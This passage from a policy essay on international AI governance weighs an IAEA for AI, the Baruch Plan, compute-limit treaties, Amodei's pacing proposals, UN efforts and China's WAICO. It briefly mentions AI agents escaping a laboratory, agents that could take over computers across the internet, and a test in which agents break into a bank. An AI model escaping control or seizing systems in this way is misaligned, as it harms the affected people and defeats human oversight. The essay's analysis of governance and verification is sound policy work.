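- the prime ministers of Norway (Jonas Gahr Støre), Finland (Petteri Orpo), Australia (Anthony Albanese), Canada (Mark Carney), Denmark (Mette Frederiksen), Estonia (Kristen Michal), Iceland (Kristrún Frostadóttir), Ireland (Micheál Martin), the Netherlands (Rob Jetten), Singapore (Lawrence Wong) and Spain (Pedro Sánchez);
- the presidents of Finland (Alexander Stubb), Kazakhstan (Kassym-Jomart Tokayev), Kenya (William Ruto), Latvia (Edgars Rinkēvičs), Moldova (Maia Sandu) and South Africa (Cyril Ramaphosa);
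- the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen;
- the foreign ministers of Bahrain (Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani), Türkiye (Hakan Fidan) and the United Arab Emirates (Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan).

That makes 22 people from 20 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, including France two days earlier, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United States, China and Britain had still not joined.

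The text commits nobody to an inspectorate, only to "explore creating" an institution, which might "enable" verification merely by publishing methods for others to use. The request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory. Still, the leaders would give a single body responsibility for standards, verification and emergency meetings, which no existing organisation combines for AI. The emergency meetings also add to the IAEA model, because the IAEA's Board normally acts on a suspected breach of the rules, whereas a developer could cross a capability threshold without breaking any rules.

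### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of those stress its limits. The review included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case and left out commentary that merely attacks the comparison, so such commentary does not account for the emphasis on limits.

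The most common objection is that trained models would be harder for inspectors to account for than plutonium, which is scarce, radioactive and hard to make. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the plant's accounts show a gap. A trained model is a file, so someone can copy it while the original stays in place and the accounts still balance.

Defenders of a modified version of the IAEA model would count chips instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive data centres. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one, since many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regulators,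 backed by a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that comply could import the most advanced chips.

That would help inspectors find new training projects, but not models that already exist. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips but concede that chips, which give off no radiation, are harder to detect than uranium. They add that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Belfield also admits that the proposal would lose much of its appeal if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less computing power or across scattered sites.

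Setting an AI equivalent of the significant quantity would also be difficult. Belfield uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic used to train a model). The threshold is a proxy for danger, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Eight kilograms of plutonium stay equally dangerous over the decades, but as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations. A fixed threshold would then miss models as dangerous as those it once caught. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems, and that would make the problem worse.

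Critics also make the weaker objection that states ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build frontier models. The IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations, because the state signs the safeguards agreement and then makes the owners comply. The OPCW inspects chemical firms in the same way. AI companies could resist harder, since they are richer and know more about their technology than most regulators do, but a government that wanted to let inspectors in could pass a law requiring companies to admit them.

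Speed is a more serious difference. The IAEA can work with a detection goal of a month because a state needs at least weeks to turn stolen material into a bomb. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks the equivalent interval for AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might also take months. Nobody knows yet how long it is, but if it is short, periodic visits are useless and monitoring has to be continuous. Brundage hopes trustworthy AI auditors could do some of this work, but doesn't claim to know which risks they could cover.

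The bargain is harder to copy than the inspections. Belfield proposes rewarding countries with chips, while Trager and colleagues propose access to markets and safe AI technology. Either could attract countries without an advanced AI industry. But the United States designs most of the leading chips and hosts many of the leading developers, so an agency has few such rewards to offer it. Sharing technology also carries risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

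The leading powers could gain protection from each other and from newcomers. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the prospect of such protection made the NPT possible. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The two agreed two decades later, when each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that there will be a similar basis for agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean and see a benefit in mutual restraint. Several other scholars in the review note that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger.

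Hatz replies that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because the comparison supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study the IAEA, but they do not show that a similar agency for AI would work.

Krawec offers a more practical defence by considering the agency's verification tools separately, discussing three of 24 in detail. Independent researchers could quickly build a public database of AI developments without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies would be somewhat harder. A confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest match to nuclear accounting, scores lowest for feasibility because it needs an authority with the power to demand it. However, the database would contain only what had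 already become public, so a company or state could keep a development out of it by keeping it secret.

Other defenders think verification depends on preparation. Baker, another scholar in Hatz's review, concludes from nuclear arms control that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. Belfield would begin with joint testing by national institutes, then agree safeguards and monitor compliance, and only then try inspecting data centres. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

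## The case for joint development or agreed limits on the most powerful systems

An inspectorate on the IAEA model could confirm that a developer tests its systems and guards them well, but it would not stop companies and governments from competing to build stronger ones. Some people think this competition is itself the danger, and they want states either to build the most powerful systems together or to agree that nobody will build them for now. Governments considered both approaches for nuclear energy in 1946.

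### The Baruch Plan

Early that year a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five advisers, led by David Lilienthal, how the world might control atomic energy. They rejected a treaty that left nuclear plants under national control and relied on inspections. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess at each government's intentions. The advisers wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only harmless work to individual countries. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

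Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN in June 1946. It added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan that December, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

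Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of the Baruch Plan Hatz reviews, blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. The order of the steps also made the plan harder to accept, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this that rivals will not see an AI plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A fairer plan might have failed too, since Stalin's bomb project was already well under way.

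Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in this history. For a few years after 1944, the shock of the bomb led powerful people to seriously consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up the American monopoly.

### What people mean by a CERN for AI

The version of "CERN for AI" closest to the original CERN is a shared computing centre where scientists do open research and publish the results. The European Commission made this comparison in February 2025 when it announced plans for large public-private computing centres. Such a centre could give researchers access to equipment they cannot afford, but it would not slow down any AI developer. It might also struggle to reach the frontier. CERN's members had to pool their money, whereas several companies already build frontier models alone. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*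 (2026) calls their building programme the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

Other people mean a laboratory for safety research, like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe. Such a laboratory would not limit what companies could build.

The most ambitious version is a single laboratory that does all frontier work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) combines such a laboratory with a ban on the same work everywhere else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Only the consortium could train a model with more than a set amount of computation. The paper suggests 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold Belfield uses.

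Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs and would check that other members did the same. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track what their customers do. That seems too optimistic, because Google trains its models in its own data centres and would be policing itself. Members would stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to any member that broke the rules and any country that refused to join.

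The consortium's researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and redesign them until they were provably safe. They would build stronger models only after that. They would share results with all member states, probably beginning with medical and scientific discoveries.

The laboratory would have no internet connection, and staff who leaked secrets could go to prison. To show that this can work, Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, secret although 130,000 people worked on it. But Soviet spies penetrated the project, and Ord, another scholar in Hatz's review, concludes that an AI laboratory with equally tight security would still leak its key ideas. Such a leak could be dangerous because the consortium might learn how to get the same abilities from a smaller model. Hausenloy and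 colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could use that method to make their own largest models much more capable.

They also concede that a single laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different approaches. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though that would be harder to secure. They do not discuss whether states would agree to the ban.

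### Red lines

States could also agree on limits without building anything together. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI system may do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, organised the appeal with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025 (CeSIA, 2025). The first signatories were 200 prominent politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, according to an encyclopaedia entry, *Global call for AI red lines*.

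The text does not specify where the lines should be. The organisers suggested examples, such as bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI systems that pass themselves off as people. Leaving the list open made it easier to gather signatures, but governments would still have to negotiate every line. The appeal also does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* describes one possible arrangement, in which a treaty sets the rules, national regulators impose the penalties and an international body modelled on the IAEA carries out standard tests.

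A red line has the advantage of specifying the harm directly, whereas a limit on training compute is a proxy for it. However, compliance with a red line is harder to check. Inspectors can estimate how much computation a data centre has done, but no set of tests can prove that a model will never help someone make a weapon. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the signatories wanted.

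### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The researchers think nobody knows how to keep such a system under control, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt that could last decades.

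The draft would make it illegal to train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or to add more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training to an existing one. Anyone planning a run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to show the code and data to an international technical body and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to agree in writing before the run could begin. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but the training limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so its developers could not train it again without an exemption.

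Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second at full speed and might reach half that in real training. At that rate they would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the limit on chips makes the banned runs impractical. But they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about two weeks, so a small group could train a model that needed approval without asking for it.

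The most unusual part of the draft is a ban on research into better ways of building general AI. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, after a little over four years of research, abilities that now take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take only 10<sup>22</sup>, a level at which the draft requires no permission. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. Governments would enforce the ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the researchers who have the necessary skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

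The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Violators would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or a military attack. Members could also act against countries outside the treaty.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several treaty proposals and finds that most limit training compute, although some researchers want to combine this limit with other measures. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, if anyone could predict them.

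### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for much less. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reports, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories from frontier AI companies. The letter contains no prohibition, threshold or penalty. Its signatories want governments to be able to slow AI development later. They argue that no company or country can slow it alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

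Two months later the head of one of those companies called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. His second was that, after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared a similar group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet within six to twelve months. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

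In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let the evaluators in, and the government could block risky training. The law would also set a "speed limit", under which a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.

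Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic's embedded evaluators can check whether it keeps both promises, but it made them voluntarily and can drop them.

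One criticism of the plan is that it would slow development too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. The arithmetic supports this criticism. If a company trained a leading model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up less than 8% of that time, and its researchers could keep working with the previous model. A 90-day wait would take up about half.

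In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This objection is weaker against the November proposals, because a law would bind Anthropic too and Amodei wants individual states to remain free to go further.

The international step is weaker than the national ones. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while continuing to deny China advanced chips, and he promises that the United States can pace AI development without losing its lead. A Chinese official could fairly see this as a way to preserve the American advantage, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

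### Would strict limits be worth the cost?

A single laboratory would concentrate power in whoever ran it. Scher and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that, on the present course, between one and ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes the consortium, promises "democratic oversight". But some of the consortium's most important members would not be democracies, and with every rival project banned, nobody could build a competing system if the consortium's managers abused their position. The objection is weaker against a halt, because nobody would have the superintelligence, but a halt would still give two governments a veto over advanced AI research everywhere else.

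Any limit also tempts members to cheat, for the same reason that governments hesitate to restrain their own developers. A treaty could even raise the reward for cheating, since a secret project would have no competition. Scher and colleagues think leaders would keep to a halt once they understood the danger, because nobody gains by being first to build a superintelligence that kills everyone, including its builders. But a leader who puts that risk at 10% and expects the winner to dominate the world might take the chance. The treaty is therefore most stable among governments that already share Scher and colleagues' fears, and the paper acknowledges that the American and Chinese governments do not.

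Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a halt of several decades would result in many millions of preventable deaths. Supporters of strict limits would keep existing models in use and allow specialised systems for fields such as medicine. That would preserve some of AI's benefits, but Amodei expects the largest ones to come from the general systems that a halt would stop.

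Keeping existing models in use also makes cheating easier, because the chips that run them must be kept too. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with chips might break out of the treaty quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry could take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips even though this would leave less warning of a breakout.

Supporters reply that weaker bodies would not stop the race. A scientific panel can describe the danger and an inspector can report it, but neither would have a limit to enforce. That is true of either body on its own, but Scher and colleagues would themselves begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and work up to the ban as political support grew. They also warn that chips will be harder to find the more widely they spread. A body that started counting them now would make a later limit easier to enforce, even if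 it had no power to impose one.

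## The case for a universal body, from the United Nations to China's proposal

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would give the United States and China a veto over advanced AI research everywhere. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would agree on limits first and then approach other governments. Supporters of a universal body object to both plans because AI will affect jobs, schools and wars in countries that have no frontier developer, and people there would have to live with rules that a few governments wrote with their own interests in mind.

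The case for a universal body is practical as well as moral. A club of countries can bind only its members, while companies can build data centres outside it and sell to users anywhere. A government that had no part in writing a rule has little reason to enforce it, particularly against a company that brings investment. India, for example, never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory. Resentment only partly explains India's decision, since it also had hostile neighbours, but the treaty's unequal terms gave it a respectable reason to stay out.

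In July 2025 the Vatican sent a message on behalf of Pope Leo XIV to the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva, encouraging participants to establish "coordinated local and global governance of AI". The message makes a moral case based on the dignity and freedoms of every human being, which gives people in every country an equal claim. It does not name an institution to do the governing.

### The UN route

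In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts, who served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), covers seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none.

The experts considered a new AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. They thought governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They didn't specify how serious the risks would have to be, so governments can disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face was enough. In the meantime, they proposed lighter measures, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, a training network and a global fund to help poorer countries. The General Assembly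 has since created the panel and the dialogue, though the dialogue meets only once a year.

The Global Dialogue opened with a debate at the General Assembly in September 2025. A day earlier, the United States had told the Security Council that it rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The first full session followed in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres told delegates there that every country now had a seat at the table, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He asked them for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and called public investment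 in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN training network, and he promised to send the Assembly his recommendations for the global fund.

At the meeting, the two leading AI powers made arguments largely unrelated to common tests for frontier models. Washington said that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow inequality between countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Stack, a technology news site, saw signs that UN leaders wanted the next session to start considering an international treaty.

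### A framework within a year

Guterres has since become more insistent. In September he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable for what they build, as manufacturers are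 in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

This plan goes further than the advisory body's proposals, because independent oversight requires someone outside the companies to check them. But a Secretary-General can only ask for it, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the plan for nearly all of the year he allowed.

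The November 2027 deadline is tight, but governments negotiated the UN climate convention in about fifteen months, partly by leaving out binding cuts in emissions. An AI framework finished by the deadline would probably leave the hardest questions for later too.

### China's organisation

China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Chinese officials said that it would complement existing efforts and that the UN should remain the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. WAICO nevertheless operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes.

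On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, which will be the organisation's permanent seat (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Guterres attended. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a project that represents European standards bodies in China, lists the first 37 members:

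- Asia, where SESEC also counts Russia: Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam;
- Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia;
- Latin America and the Caribbean: Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela;
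- Europe, where SESEC also counts Georgia: Belarus, Georgia and Serbia.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries hold nearly half the world's people. The group does not include India, and its true share is closer to two-fifths. China alone accounts for over 40% of the group's population.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyses the agreement article by article. Any state can apply to join. A Council of all the members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help countries build skills, encourage open-source development, and align members' governance rules and technical standards. None of the functions Magliveras lists involves testing models or inspecting developers.

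The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can make the decision, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 18 votes could be enough, and China would have no veto. Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. With the Council's approval, the organisation can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments.

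The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that an organisation that small could adopt a decision with a single vote in favour. The only other member present would have to abstain, since one vote out of two falls short of the two-thirds majority required. The larger worry is that few of the other signatories will ratify it, which would leave the organisation barely international.

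On 6 November, China became the first member to ratify, through a decision of the NPC Standing Committee (2026), which acts for its parliament between full sessions. The organisation had 38 founding members by then, and China's foreign ministry still described it as in preparation (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

### What China says it is for

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He promised to help poorer countries close the gap in AI to prevent "new historical injustice". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that China plans about 5,000 training places, and that Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), published by the state newspaper Economic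 Daily, argues that governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. In CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), scholars at Tsinghua University make a similar argument and credit WAICO with giving the Global South a stronger voice.

At the Security Council on 23 September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation and emergency response but asked governments to give development and security equal weight. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarise the speech as a call for solidarity and for AI that benefits humanity. The United States could agree with nearly all of this without changing its policies.

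*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) makes the fullest argument for the UN route with Chinese backing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, and the writing group came from Chinese institutions. The report calls for a framework centred on the UN and mentions WAICO only as one Chinese contribution to it. It finds that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news coverage, so part of the rise reflects journalists' growing interest in AI.

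The report also blames export controls and "technological blockades" for weakening other countries' ability and willingness to cooperate on safety. This criticism of American policy matters for institutional design. The proposals by Belfield and by Scher and colleagues would both use access to chips to reward or punish governments, which Chinese negotiators would recognise as the policy they already object to.

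### What poorer countries ask for

The summit in Barbados was about safety, but participants devoted much of their effort to access. They wanted support for keeping frontier models under human control, and they proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

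Most countries cannot yet assess a frontier model themselves, and a vote in a universal body is of little use without that ability. Capacity building is therefore part of what would make universal membership meaningful, although a training course in Nairobi does nothing to stop agents from escaping a laboratory in San Francisco. Nor will five thousand training places spread over several continents build many national testing institutes.

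China already offers something more substantial, AI models that anyone can download. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released just before the Shanghai conference, was among the three strongest models on one index in August and cost much less to run than its American rivals. Once a country has downloaded such a model, neither American firms nor Beijing can take it away. But Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba and other firms whether foreigners should still be allowed to download new models.

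Open models also make the safety problem harder, because nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Veronika Blablová, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), cites studies finding that users can get around the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones. Blablová thinks WAICO could help if it encouraged stricter testing.

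### Whose influence?

In the same CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes the harshest charge, that China is building parallel institutions to make state control of information look normal, and that it can do this without replacing the UN. Officials who attend Chinese training and adopt Chinese technical standards may carry those practices into other meetings. SESEC is more cautious. It compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending, and leaves open whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese-led standards. No Western or strongly Western-aligned country is a member, as India's World points out, and this does nothing to ease such fears.

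China wants influence, and so does the United States, as its testing institute has openly said. But on paper, WAICO's members remain free to disagree with Beijing, because China can be outvoted and any member can leave with a year's notice. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the launch and two months later signed the Call for Control, which China has not joined. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa, which are both WAICO members, signed it too.

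But formal votes matter less in an organisation whose largest member hosts the headquarters and supplies most of the technology. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents, and sees WAICO so far as mostly bringing together work China was already doing with individual countries. That view seems the most plausible, given that WAICO has barely started work. It also means much of the influence Caster fears would exist without WAICO.

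### Does including everyone mean weak rules?

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that international dialogue must rest on consensus. Because consensus lets any member block a decision, a body run on these terms could agree on very little that Russia did not want.

Smaller groups have the same trouble, which is the best answer to this charge, because limiting membership does not make unwilling governments restrain their developers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, took about two years to negotiate the first binding international treaty on AI, according to GPPi, a Berlin think tank. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), the treaty's principles apply to public authorities, but each government may choose whether to apply them to private companies, which build the frontier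 models, or to deal with those companies in some other way. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified the treaty.

Majority voting avoids the veto, but the countries a treaty is meant to restrain can refuse to join it. In 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no country that has such weapons has joined. A majority of countries without frontier developers could likewise pass a strict AI treaty, but OpenAI and Anthropic could carry on as before if the United States did not join.

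Supporters of the UN route can also reply that weak agreements sometimes lead to stronger ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed its members to little more than research and cooperation, but two years later they used it as the framework for agreeing the limits in the Montreal Protocol. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for what Guterres wants. However, the Vienna Convention had only 28 signatories, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and not every UN member had joined until 2009.

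## The case against a new organisation

Some opponents of a new AI organisation think a universal body would take far too long to build, and others do not want one at all. They also disagree about what to do instead. The American and Russian governments want each state to control AI within its own borders. Many lawyers and scholars would build on national laws and existing institutions. Others want willing countries to act together without waiting for the rest.

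### The American position

The United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That July, President Trump issued an executive order on AI exports which, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, aimed to get other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worry about existential risk was an "ideological fixation". The United States argued that week that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports.

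In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, set out the administration's alternative at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains. He urged governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" and to form partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Trump sounded milder in November, when he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind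 China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

In his best argument, Kratsios told the Council that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. Voters can remove a legislature that writes a bad AI law, but not the board of an international agency, which would include some of America's rivals. An agency that could stop a training run would have power over some of the largest American companies, and Congress might find it hard to take that power back.

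However, a model can harm people who cannot vote where its developer works. Kenya's parliament can regulate the AI products that Kenyans buy, but it cannot regulate a test in San Francisco in which AI agents break into a Kenyan bank. Yoshua Bengio told the same Council meeting that an AI operating outside human control was a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)).

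Washington's own arrangements are also limited. In October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The force is meant to carry out an accord with six frontier developers, and it may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). A foreign government that follows Kratsios's advice would be relying on a task force without statutory authority, and perhaps on an organisation set up by the industry to regulate itself.

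### The race with China

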